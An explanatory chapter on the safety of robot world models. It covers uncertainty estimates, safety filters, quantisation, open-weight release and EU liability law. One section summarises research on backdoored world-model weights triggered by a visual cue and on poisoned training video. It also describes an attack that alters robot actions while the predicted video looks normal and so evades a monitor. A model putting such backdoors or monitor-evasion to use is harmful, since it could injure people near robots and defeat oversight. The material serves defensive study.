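A planner could avoid some of these mistakes if it had an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as a lack of metal cups, and more recordings can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness. For example, seemingly identical pushes may knock a cup off the edge of a table only half the time. This uncertainty remains however much data the developer collects, so the robot can only allow for it, for instance by keeping cups further from the edge.

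The usual way to estimate ignorance is an *ensemble*, a group of K networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. If network k predicts an average μₖ and a variance σₖ², the total variance splits into two parts:

total = (1/K) · Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The first part estimates randomness, and the second measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks predict that a familiar cup will slide 19, 20 and 21 cm, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The randomness term is 25 cm² and the disagreement term is 0.7 cm². If they predict 10, 20 and 30 cm for a metal cup, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the randomness term is 1 cm² and the disagreement term is 67 cm².

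Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks. Rollouts that began in unusual states drifted towards familiar ones, so the ensemble's disagreement shrank while its predictions moved further from the true motion. When the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. The same drift could happen with the trolley, because an empty aisle is familiar and every network might confidently predict one.

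Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors clustered where data were sparse. In one kind of error, the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Three warning signals, which required no extra training, rose with the true prediction error across 9,000 test sequences. One encodes the predicted image again and checks whether the result matches the original prediction. They used such signals to choose what to record next, and adapted the model to a new simulated environment with as few as 50 recorded trajectories. They conclude that these errors are inherently a problem of data coverage. That conclusion doesn't hold for robots in general, because more recordings can't reveal a cause that the sensors never capture.

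### Penalising risky predictions

MOPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, makes a policy pessimistic about uncertain predictions. It replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty, usually taken from an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with twenty fast pushes, let the reward be the cup's predicted distance from the edge and u the standard deviation of the prediction. With λ = 1, the chance of picking a fast push falls from 92% to about 33%, and with λ = 2 to about 3%.

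MOPO guarantees that a policy earns at least as much reward in reality as in the penalised model, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough. The developer can't check the condition on u for situations missing from the data. If every model in the ensemble makes the same false prediction, u is small and the penalty almost disappears. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models, reducing the reward for parts of a rollout that a separate network rates as unreliable.

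A penalty on uncertainty doesn't tell the policy which outcomes are dangerous. SafeDreamer, a safety-oriented version of Dreamer, therefore predicts a safety cost separately from the reward. If J_r is the expected reward of a policy π and J_c its expected cost, the aim is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost. Training maximises J_r − μ · (J_c − d), and raises the weight μ whenever the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The limit applies to an average. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01 per trip, a policy that causes one collision in every hundred trips meets it. The costs are also predictions, so the route past the hidden trolley would satisfy the constraint with a predicted cost of zero. Wang and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's results as simulated and its transfer to other settings as an open question.

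### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out, whatever policy proposed it. Filters that work in a world model's latent space usually learn a safety value V, defined by

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is negative if state z is already a failure, and z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the lowest value of ℓ from z onward if the robot acts as safely as it can, so a negative V means failure is unavoidable. The filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a state with V above a small threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

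V is computed from the world model's own rollouts, so errors in them can make the filter miss a danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car entering a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place, so the filter did not detect the danger. The paper's filter, UNISafe, also treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure and steers the robot away from it. It was tested in simulation and on a real Franka arm, including in the block-stacking game Jenga.

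Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case that UNISafe misses. They trained a world model of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. It then looks for the lowest safety value within a radius q of the new prediction:

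V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The radius grows after large errors, so the filter becomes more cautious when the model has recently been wrong.

Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded commands, half from failed attempts and half from successful ones. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the recordings contained a sudden jerk, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the camera images reached the world model late, the new filter rescued twice as many attempts as the next best filter. In a closed-loop simulation with errors added to the model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot, while the new filter completed more tasks.

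This is good evidence that checking predictions against observations helps, but a tomato on the floor is a mild failure. The filter can also react only to errors that have already appeared, so it would miss the forgotten trolley until the trolley came back into view.

### What calibration guarantees

Several of these filters use *conformal calibration*, which sets an alarm threshold from recorded examples. Suppose a filter gives each action a danger score, and a developer has 99 recorded actions known to be unsafe. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through, provided it comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones (statisticians call this *exchangeability*).

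Each unsafe action has a 5% chance of getting through. If a policy proposes twenty unsafe actions and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Refusing an action helps only if the fallback policy is safe.

Guarantees that sound similar can cover different things. Seo and colleagues calibrate UNISafe on familiar data, which limits how often it mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. Cao and Bansal's guarantee concerns how often the prediction error exceeds the radius q. With the settings from their robot tests and a ten-second run, the guarantee is that, with 75% probability, this happens in no more than about 56% of steps. The filter may do much better in practice, but such a loose bound is little evidence of safety. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety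 guarantee, and that a filter's own interventions can break the exchangeability assumption.

Calibrating a safety filter cannot restore information that the world model's encoder discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, a filter that reads only that state and the proposed action must make the same decision in both, so it can catch the unsafe one only by refusing the safe one too. The paper measures this effect by grouping examples with similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculating the share of safe examples that are in a cell with an unsafe one. If that share is 30%, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of the safe examples to catch every unsafe one.

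In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to detect danger, each held to the same limit on missed dangers. Two read the world model's latent state, one with safety labels in the model's training and one without. The third used a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger, and it refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder could therefore register a trolley that the world model leaves out, as long as the trolley appears in the images the encoder receives.

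Prediction errors can also serve as an alarm, even without a full safety filter. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a world model detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. Such an alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a gust of wind or a faulty sensor, and it protects the robot only if there is time to respond. *MEND* (2026) also tries to correct the prediction by finding the suspicious parts of a predicted scene and moving them towards familiar states. This may repair a distorted gripper, but it might also erase a real object that was rare in the model's training data.

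### Protection outside the world model

Engineers can also limit a robot's commands with a mechanism that doesn't use the world model at all. The main kinds rely on different assumptions:

| Mechanism | What it does | What it can guarantee | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based shield | Blocks or replaces commands that break a written rule | The robot never carries out a forbidden command | The rule covers the danger, and the measured state is correct |
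| Control barrier function | Changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot in a safe region | The robot stays in that region | The equations of motion and the limits on disturbances hold |
| Predictive safety filter | Passes a command only if a safe continuation exists | The robot meets its constraints with a chosen probability | The motion model is adequate, and the calculation finishes in time |
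| Runtime assurance | Switches to a trusted backup controller | The robot stays within the backup's verified range | The switch happens early enough |

An independent speed limiter would have prevented the trolley collision. Suppose a laser scanner measures how far the robot can see, and the limiter assumes there could be an obstacle anywhere beyond that distance. With 0.8 m of visible floor, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the same brakes, the robot can stop in time from speeds up to about 1.28 m/s. The limiter would have slowed it to that speed even though the world model predicted a clear aisle. This works only if the scanner detects low trolleys, the floor isn't slippery and nothing moves towards the robot.

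Wang and colleagues stress that the layers of protection should rely on partly independent sensors and models. If the limiter and the planner used the same camera, one fault could make both fail. A simple limiter also can't handle every danger. Stopping is sensible when there is an obstacle in an aisle, but an arm that stops while holding a hot pan over someone's lap is still dangerous.

### Tampered data and models

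Attackers can cause errors deliberately. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can change only a world model's weights before its release. The victim then trains or runs a robot controller with the model, using clean data. In simulated control tasks, the controller behaved almost normally until a certain visual cue appeared, then shifted towards an action the attacker had chosen. In the strongest cases, this happened at every step when the cue was visible. Ordinary checks on clean data didn't reliably reveal the tampering, even though the controller's success rate fell as low as about 75% of normal.

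Moderate retraining on clean data left the hidden fault in place, while stronger retraining removed it but badly damaged normal control. A detector could recognise the cue during operation but couldn't restore the correct action. The researchers did not test whether the cue would work in front of a physical camera.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who alters the video in robot recordings. The recordings still look safe and would train a normal policy if used directly, but when a world model uses them to generate new training experience, the result can be harmful. The researchers showed the full chain, from altered video to compromised policy, for one policy trained by reinforcement learning, and only a proof of concept for vision-language-action models. According to Wang and colleagues, the compromised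 policy was tested in a simulator. Liu and colleagues point out that one compromised generator could produce many bad training examples and so affect policies that never used the original data.

An attacker may also be able to alter a robot's camera images slightly while it operates. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* shows that such changes can cause errors in planning, training and policy tests that share a world model. Training the encoder on altered images made four kinds of world model, including Cosmos 3, considerably more robust. This defence targets small changes to images and doesn't address tampered weights.

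Watching a world-action model's predicted video is not a reliable safeguard. Wang and colleagues describe BadWAM, a simulated attack that changed the robot's actions and made tasks fail while the predicted video stayed nearly the same. A monitor would also have to check the commands sent to the robot.

The attacks on robot policies described here caused failures in simulation. A related driving study used real laser-scanner data from staged scenes, and the planner produced a different path, but no vehicle drove it. These experiments show that tampering can change a controller's behaviour and escape common checks. It is reasonable to infer that tampering could injure someone near a real robot, but none of the experiments demonstrated this.

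## What does open release change about safety?

When a developer publishes a world model's weights, others can examine and change the model, and the developer can no longer take it back or see how they use it. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over a network. NVIDIA offers Cosmos 3 Nano both ways. *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, NVIDIA's page for the model's reasoning half, offers a download and a free trial endpoint with its own terms of service.

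| | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Anyone can read the weights and record the model's internal signals | Only the provider can |
| Test | Anyone, with any input the model takes | Users, within the inputs and terms the service allows |
| Modify | Anyone with enough hardware | The provider, or customers if it sells retraining |
| Monitor | Each operator sees only its own use | The provider can see every request |
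| Correct | The developer publishes a new version, and each user has to install it | The provider updates the model for everyone |
| Withdraw | The developer can delete the page, but existing copies still work | The provider can close an account or the whole service |

If NVIDIA closed the trial, the downloaded copies would still run as before. In July 2026, the page for Nano showed 220,518 downloads in the previous month, although one user can account for many of them.

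### The case for openness

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a language model carries the assumptions of whoever trained it, and that publishing the weights lets other people inspect and revise those assumptions. For world models, the practical benefit is outside testing. Outsiders can also test hosted models, as Chu and colleagues did with Kling, but only through the inputs the provider accepts. NVIDIA describes the hosted trial of Nano as making video from text or image prompts, so a laboratory that wants to feed in a gripper's movements and see whether a cup falls probably needs to download the model.

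A downloaded model also stays the same, which makes failures reproducible. The hosted model Sora 2 lost most of its Physics-IQ score within six months, and nobody outside OpenAI could go back to the earlier version. With Nano, a developer can rerun a failed prediction with the same starting noise. According to the community serving recipe *Cosmos3-Nano*, this repeats the output exactly only on the same hardware, so a useful failure record has to include the GPU type.

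It also has to include the exact revision of the weights, because the files behind a model's name can change. In *FP8 checkpoint for Cosmos3-Nano*, wkutak proposed replacing the 16-bit transformer weights on the official page with 8-bit ones and leaving the model card unchanged. The page marks the proposal as merged. Someone who downloaded "Cosmos3-Nano" before that change may therefore have different weights from someone who downloaded it afterward.

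Running the model locally matters most when the robot uses it while moving. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s travels 30 cm during a 0.2-second network delay, and it can't use a hosted model at all when the connection drops. Runway supports Praxis-1 on Jetson Thor, a computer that fits on the robot.

Finally, a site can train the model on its own failures. If wet cups keep slipping from a gripper in one canteen, the operator can record the slips and add them to the training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows a world model, fine-tuned for its target setting, generating failures when given faulty actions. The evidence is a set of selected example videos, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often. A hosted provider could sell the same retraining, but the canteen would have to share its footage and wait for the provider to update the model.

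### The case for caution

The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every check before release more important.

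Suppose NVIDIA discovered that Nano predicts dropped glasses will bounce, and published a corrected version. The July page listed 13 fine-tuned models, nine quantised versions and one merge, all made from Nano. A quantised version is easy to remake from the corrected weights if someone still maintains it. A fine-tuned model is harder to correct. Its owner can repeat the fine-tuning, or add the difference between NVIDIA's new and old weights to their own, but the fine-tuning may have altered the same weights that the correction changes. Either way, the owner has to test the result.

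The number of copies can grow much larger. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small language models. Such counts leave out private and untagged copies.

Someone can also upload a tampered copy under a plausible name, and the backdoor experiments on world models suggest that ordinary tests might not reveal it. With the genuine weights, attackers can calculate how each pixel of a camera image affects the prediction. They can then change the most influential pixels slightly, repeating this offline until the model predicts that a cup will stay on the table when it should fall. Attackers of a hosted model have to work from its outputs, and the provider may notice their queries. Open weights also help defenders, who need them to train a model to resist such changes.

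The last concern is that many robots could share one model and therefore its faults. NVIDIA lists 40 organisations that use Cosmos, including 1X, Agility Robotics, Figure AI and Toyota Research Institute, though some may only generate training data with it. Suppose ten manufacturers each face a 5% chance that their world model has a certain dangerous fault. The expected number affected is 0.5, whether or not they share a model. But the chance that all ten have the fault is practically zero if their models are independent, and 5% if they share one model and none of them removes the fault by retraining.

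Manufacturers that relied on one popular hosted model would also share its faults, but the provider could correct a fault for everyone at once. Open weights let manufacturers modify their own copies, so their models need not keep the same faults. Sharing a model is most harmful when one company uses it for both a robot's policy and the simulator that tests it. If both come from Cosmos, they can be wrong about the same glass, and the robot will pass the test despite the error.

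### Limits on the model card

In its card for *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA warns users not to treat Nano's outputs as "physically accurate simulation, reliable ground-truth reasoning, or safety-certified decision making", because the model has no explicit physics simulator and only approximates contact, object permanence and physical laws. Quality drops further in unfamiliar environments and in "safety-critical edge cases", where robot developers would most like to rely on it. Anyone using Nano for robot control needs additional validation, external constraints, a safety analysis of the whole system and guardrails suited to the task.

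This does not fit well with NVIDIA's summary page, which advertises "physics-grounded simulation" for evaluating outcomes in closed loop. The card is more reliable because it agrees with the independent tests of physical plausibility.

The guardrails that come with Nano are a list of blocked words, a classifier that checks the text prompt, another that checks the finished video for unsafe content, and a program that blurs faces. None of them checks physics, so a clip of a cup rising beside an open gripper should pass every filter. Detecting that kind of error takes a judge model trained for the task, like the one Chu and colleagues trained, and even that one is often wrong.

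The filters are also optional. The card's example requests set "guardrails" to true, and the user can change it to false. According to *Cosmos3-Nano*, whoever runs the server can also start it without any filters, and then no request can turn them back on. The filters add negligible delay to video generation, so speed is little reason to do this. On a hosted service the provider decides whether to load the filters, but people who download the model often run the server themselves and can make that choice.

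### What compression does to a world model

NVIDIA tests Nano only in the 16-bit format BF16. *Quantisation* stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, mainly to make the model smaller. The third-party copy *Cosmos3 Nano nf4* takes up 11 GB instead of about 34 GB. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Nano* offers the reasoning half in a 4-bit format for robots' onboard computers.

The makers of these copies tend to check how the output looks. *Cosmos3 Nano FP8* describes the 8-bit version as "near-indistinguishable from BF16" and mentions hands and text as the hard cases. In *Cosmos3 Nano NVFP4*, wfen's 4-bit version passed a test of image similarity to another 4-bit version. Neither check establishes whether a gripper still moves as commanded.

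Two 2026 papers measured the effect on task success for other models. *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues) tested DINO-WM, which plans in the latent space of a pretrained image encoder. *Predict Before You Deploy* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) tested five world-action models, including the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos Policy. The figures are success rates in per cent.

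| Model and task | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, navigation past a wall, simple rounding | 94 | 96 | 42 | 0 |
| The same, with OmniQuant and grouped weights | 94 | 96 | 94 | 4 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, simple rounding | 94 | 90 | 10 | – |
| Cosmos Policy, LIBERO simulator | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Cosmos Policy, RoboCasa simulator | 67.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
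| Cosmos Policy, real cup (20 trials each) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 85 |

Compressing models to 8 bits reduced performance only slightly in these tests. *Where Bits Matter in World Model Planning* (2026) also found that DINO-WM was stable at 8 and 6 bits, sensitive at 4 and broken at 3, and that its image encoder was the most sensitive part. Below 8 bits, the number of bits alone is a poor guide to performance. Xu and colleagues compressed Cosmos Policy to 3 bits in two ways and got success rates of 97.4% with one and 20.05% with the other.

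The two versions differed in how many weights shared a scale, and the better one gave every group of 128 weights its own. Suppose the 3-bit integers run from −3 to 3. If the largest weight in a long row is 3.0, each step is worth 1, and a weight of 0.35 is rounded to 0. If the same weight is in a small group whose largest weight is 0.6, each step is worth 0.2, and 0.35 is rounded to 0.4.

Planning adds another danger, because a planner can exploit small errors in the model. Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, compressed the internal signals of small latent world models and found that success could fall by up to 100 points, even when the error in one-step predictions looked harmless. This happens because ordinary rounding makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a planner scores a push by adding two numbers, and the model rounds each number first. Push A should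 score 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, but after rounding it scores 1 + 1 = 2. Push B should score 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, but after rounding it scores 1 + 2 = 3. The planner ranks B higher in every round of its search, although B is the worse push, and goes on to try more pushes like it.

Song and Lee's remedy rounds up or down at random, so that 1.4 becomes 2 40% of the time and 1 otherwise. All candidates share one random draw, and the model makes a new draw each time it predicts. Individual errors get larger, but they no longer bias every round toward the same push. On a simulated task of picking up and placing an object, with 3-bit signals, ordinary rounding had a prediction error of 0.22 and lowered the success rate by 37.8 points. Random rounding had a larger error, 0.39, but lowered the success rate by only 7.8 points. It removed at least half the damage in all 19 affected cases on Meta-World, a set of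 simulated arm tasks, but in only 5 of 12 on a second set of control tasks.

Eight-bit signals did no damage in these experiments, and the 4-bit format NVFP4, which gives every 16 numbers their own scale, harmed only 2 of 12 tasks. These results are encouraging for the NVFP4 copies of Nano, but they come from a small latent model and may not hold for a 16-billion-parameter video generator.

On real robots, modest losses are hard to detect. The 3-bit Cosmos Policy succeeded in 17 of 20 cup trials and the original in 19, which is compatible with a true change anywhere from a 31-point loss to an 11-point gain. Simulation can also understate the difference between compression methods. In *Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), a method that protects the signals with most influence on the robot's actions beat the strongest earlier method by 2.5–8.7 points in simulation and by 12.8–17.6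 points on physical robots.

A developer can screen compressed copies of a policy without running every one on a robot. Xu and colleagues feed the same recorded observations to the original and the copy, and measure how far their actions differ. They then use a few closed-loop tests to set thresholds for acceptable differences. The method correctly classified 21 of 28 new configurations and left the other seven for testing, including one that had lost 33 points. The thresholds have to be set separately for each policy, because a compressed copy of Fast-WAM lost 5.4 points while a copy of Cosmos Policy lost only 0.5, even though the Fast-WAM copy's actions were closer to its original's.

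These studies cover planners and policies. No one seems to have published measurements of how quantising Nano changes its physical plausibility, response to actions or ranking of policies, so a developer who tests policies inside a 4-bit copy can't rely on results from the original.

### What further training does

Post-training can improve a model in some ways and make it worse in others. For example, Yang and colleagues found that adapting the small DreamDojo model to one humanoid made it better at showing normal tasks but worse at predicting failures. The same may happen at a site that trains a model only on successful runs.

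*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on harmless data weakened its refusal of harmful requests. No equivalent measurement seems to exist for world models, and the comparison is imperfect because Nano's filters are separate programs that don't change when the video generator is trained. But NVIDIA also filtered violent and sexual material, implausible interactions and unsafe control sequences out of the training data, and users can reintroduce all of these by training the model on their own data.

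### What does release add to misuse?

A dangerous use of an open model is a reason against release only to the extent that release makes it easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this *marginal risk*, the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Nano probably adds little to the risk of deceptive video, because other models that make more plausible robot videos, such as Wan2.2 and the closed Kling, were already available. It might make one new kind of forgery possible. Because Nano accepts a list of movements, someone could fake robot camera footage to match a real movement log, for example to blame a worker for a broken machine. Nobody seems to have tested how convincing such a forgery would be.

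A robot video model adds little to the help with hacking, or the knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, that people can already get from large language models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists several capable ones that anyone can download. A world model could add more to what physics simulators and existing robot policies offer developers of armed robots and drones, if those developers lack realistic camera footage. Nano accepts the movements of cars, robot arms, one humanoid and cameras in general. It has no drone format, but further training could add one. The size of this risk is unknown.

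Withholding a model may only delay misuse. Hedlin cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. No comparable official figure exists for world models.

The test can also miss gradual increases in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Twenty releases that each made some misuse 5% easier would together make it about 2.7 times as easy (1.05²⁰), although each might pass as negligible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that one comparison on release day isn't enough, since later fine-tuning can weaken protections. It recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation.

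For Nano, accidents look like a larger concern than misuse. A forger or a weapons developer has alternatives that are about as good, but a small robot company may have had no way to test its policy on generated video before the release. The release makes that company's robot safer if the company also runs real trials, but adds a risk that no content filter addresses if the company replaces those trials with videos from an untested 4-bit copy.

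### Measures that help

**Signed weights** let users detect tampered copies. The developer runs the weight files through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one weight changes. The developer signs the hash with a secret key. A user computes the hash of the downloaded files and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches the signed one. A match proves that the files are the ones the developer signed, but not that the model is good or that nobody tampered with it before the developer signed it. Quantising or fine-tuning changes the weights, so each derivative needs a new signature from whoever made it.

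**Provenance records** link a derivative model to its source. A useful record identifies the source model's exact revision, the training data, the compression method and the tests the maker ran. wfen's page for the 4-bit Nano is a good start, since it lists the 505 compressed layers, the parts kept at 16 bits and the number of prompts used to guide the compression. With such records, a robot manufacturer could check whether a fault reported in Nano affects the derivative in its robots.

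**Staged release** is the only measure here that works before the weights are out. Thinking Machines describes a path from monitored access through hosted fine-tuning to open weights, in which each step depends on evidence from the one before. Before publishing its language model Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst behaviour. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. In robotics, Runway announced Praxis-1 in September 2026 while partners were testing it on their own robots, and published the weights in November. A testing period before release improves safety only if bad results can delay the release.

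**Incident reporting** has to replace some of the monitoring that a hosted provider gets automatically. NVIDIA's model card has a link for reporting quality problems, risks and security vulnerabilities. If a robot knocked a cup onto someone, reproducing the incident would require a report with the weight revision, the precision, the starting noise, the GPU type, the camera images and the commands. NVIDIA could then confirm the fault and publish a warning, but it has no list of everyone who runs a copy. Manufacturers therefore have to watch for warnings themselves, including warnings about the models theirs is derived from.

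## Who must show that a robot using a downloaded model is safe?

In the European Union, the company that sells a robot under its own name must show that the robot is safe, even if it tested the robot with a model that someone else published for free. The model's developer has few obligations to that company, and EU machinery law sets no minimum accuracy for world models.

Suppose a firm downloads Cosmos 3 Nano, post-trains it on recordings of its own robot arm, and uses the resulting model to test a new policy for packing glasses. The policy does well in generated trials, so the firm approves it and sells the arm to a warehouse in Rotterdam.

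### Which rules apply, and when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive starts to cover products that reach the market |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for AI-specific requirements for machinery to apply |

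An arm sold in early December 2026 still falls under the 2006 directive. From 20 January 2027, new arms must meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. In this example, the firm makes its sale in February 2027.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was going to apply its rules for high-risk systems directly to some of these machines. Under the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), only a few of the Act's articles now apply to machinery, and the European Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

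Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that this leaves safeguards for workers unsettled until August 2028. The independent guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* takes the milder view that the protection has moved. The timing supports the guide's view, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to August 2028, and the rules for machinery will arrive no later than those if the Commission meets its deadline. But the Commission has to carry over only the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to carry over the Act's duties for component suppliers and operators.

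### Who owes what

| Role | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, which published the model | None, unless it supplies the model as a safety component | Rules for general-purpose models, if Nano is one | Possible liability if the model is part of the robot |
| The firm, which post-trained the model and makes the robot | Risk assessment, tests, technical file, CE marking, recalls | High-risk requirements, to arrive through the Machinery Regulation | Liable for a defective robot, including its software |
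| A company that later changes the robot | The maker's duties, if the change is a "substantial modification" | Same as the maker, if the robot's AI is high-risk | Liable as a manufacturer after a substantial modification outside the maker's control |
| The warehouse, which operates the robot | None, unless it modifies the robot | Hardly any | None as an operator; national negligence law may apply |

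EU workplace law also requires the warehouse, as an employer, to assess the risks of its equipment and train the people who work beside it.

### What the robot maker has to prove

The firm must identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, and reduce the risks in a fixed order: design a hazard out if it can, add protective measures if it can't, and only then rely on warnings. It records all this in a technical file, which it keeps for at least ten years.

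Some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements are strict for an arm that carries glasses. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out. If some of these goals cannot be met with the state of the art, the design must come as close to them as possible.

The file must include the results of the tests that the firm used to verify the arm. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, how the maker developed, tested and validated the system. Generated trials can go into this file, but the regulation has no threshold for their accuracy. The firm signs the declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, so it remains responsible even if Nano made a false prediction. The firm should also archive the exact weights it used so that it can defend the tests ten years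 later.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk AI in machinery, each EU country can now decide whether to allow real-world tests under an agreed plan. Trials run in a world model therefore involve less paperwork than the real-world trials needed to check their results.

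### When an outside body must check the robot

Who must assess the robot depends on what keeps people safe. In one design, the policy moves the glasses while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes near. The learned policy has no safety function, so the firm itself can normally assess the arm. In another design, a learned filter uses the camera images to determine when the arm should stop. The regulation requires an outside assessment of machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's machinery experts confirm that a notified body, an officially recognised inspection organisation, must assess systems in that category.

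The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones that are frozen after training. A frozen safety filter needs an outside check only under the broader reading. The same question affects the rules due in 2028, because the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, since a frozen filter can miss a person too.

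This question does not arise for the world model that the firm used for testing, because that model is not a component of the robot. Its errors can still lead the firm to sell robots with a bad policy. If the firm ran the same model on the robot to predict collisions, the model would become part of a safety system.

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague and leaves no record of why. From January, the makers of self-evolving machines must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But the records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks for them, so the regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

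There is still little official guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published AI Act standard, on quality management, and the rest as in development. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is due by the end of 2026 and that only draft chapters are available. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and scientific knowledge until harmonised standards exist.

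### What the model's developer owes

The AI Act's duties for model developers depend on whether Nano is a *general-purpose AI model*. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use two signs: more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token in Nano passes through about 8 billion parameters, so Nano reaches the threshold at

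10²³ / (6 · 8·10⁹) ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Nano probably qualifies. It would need about 2 trillion training tokens, which the 340 million YouTube samples in its training data would supply at about 6,000 tokens each. A compressed eight-second clip at 720p has about 43,000. The guidelines exclude models with a narrow task, such as modelling a physical system, so a small latent predictor for one robot arm would fall outside them even if training it took a great deal of compute.

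Classifying a model as general-purpose changes little for the robot maker. Developers who release such a model under a free and open-source licence must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They don't have to give downstream companies technical documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Models with a non-commercial licence, such as LingBot-World 2.0, don't qualify for this exemption. The robot maker doesn't take over NVIDIA's duties by post-training Nano, because the guidelines set the threshold for that at about a third of the computation used to train the original model.

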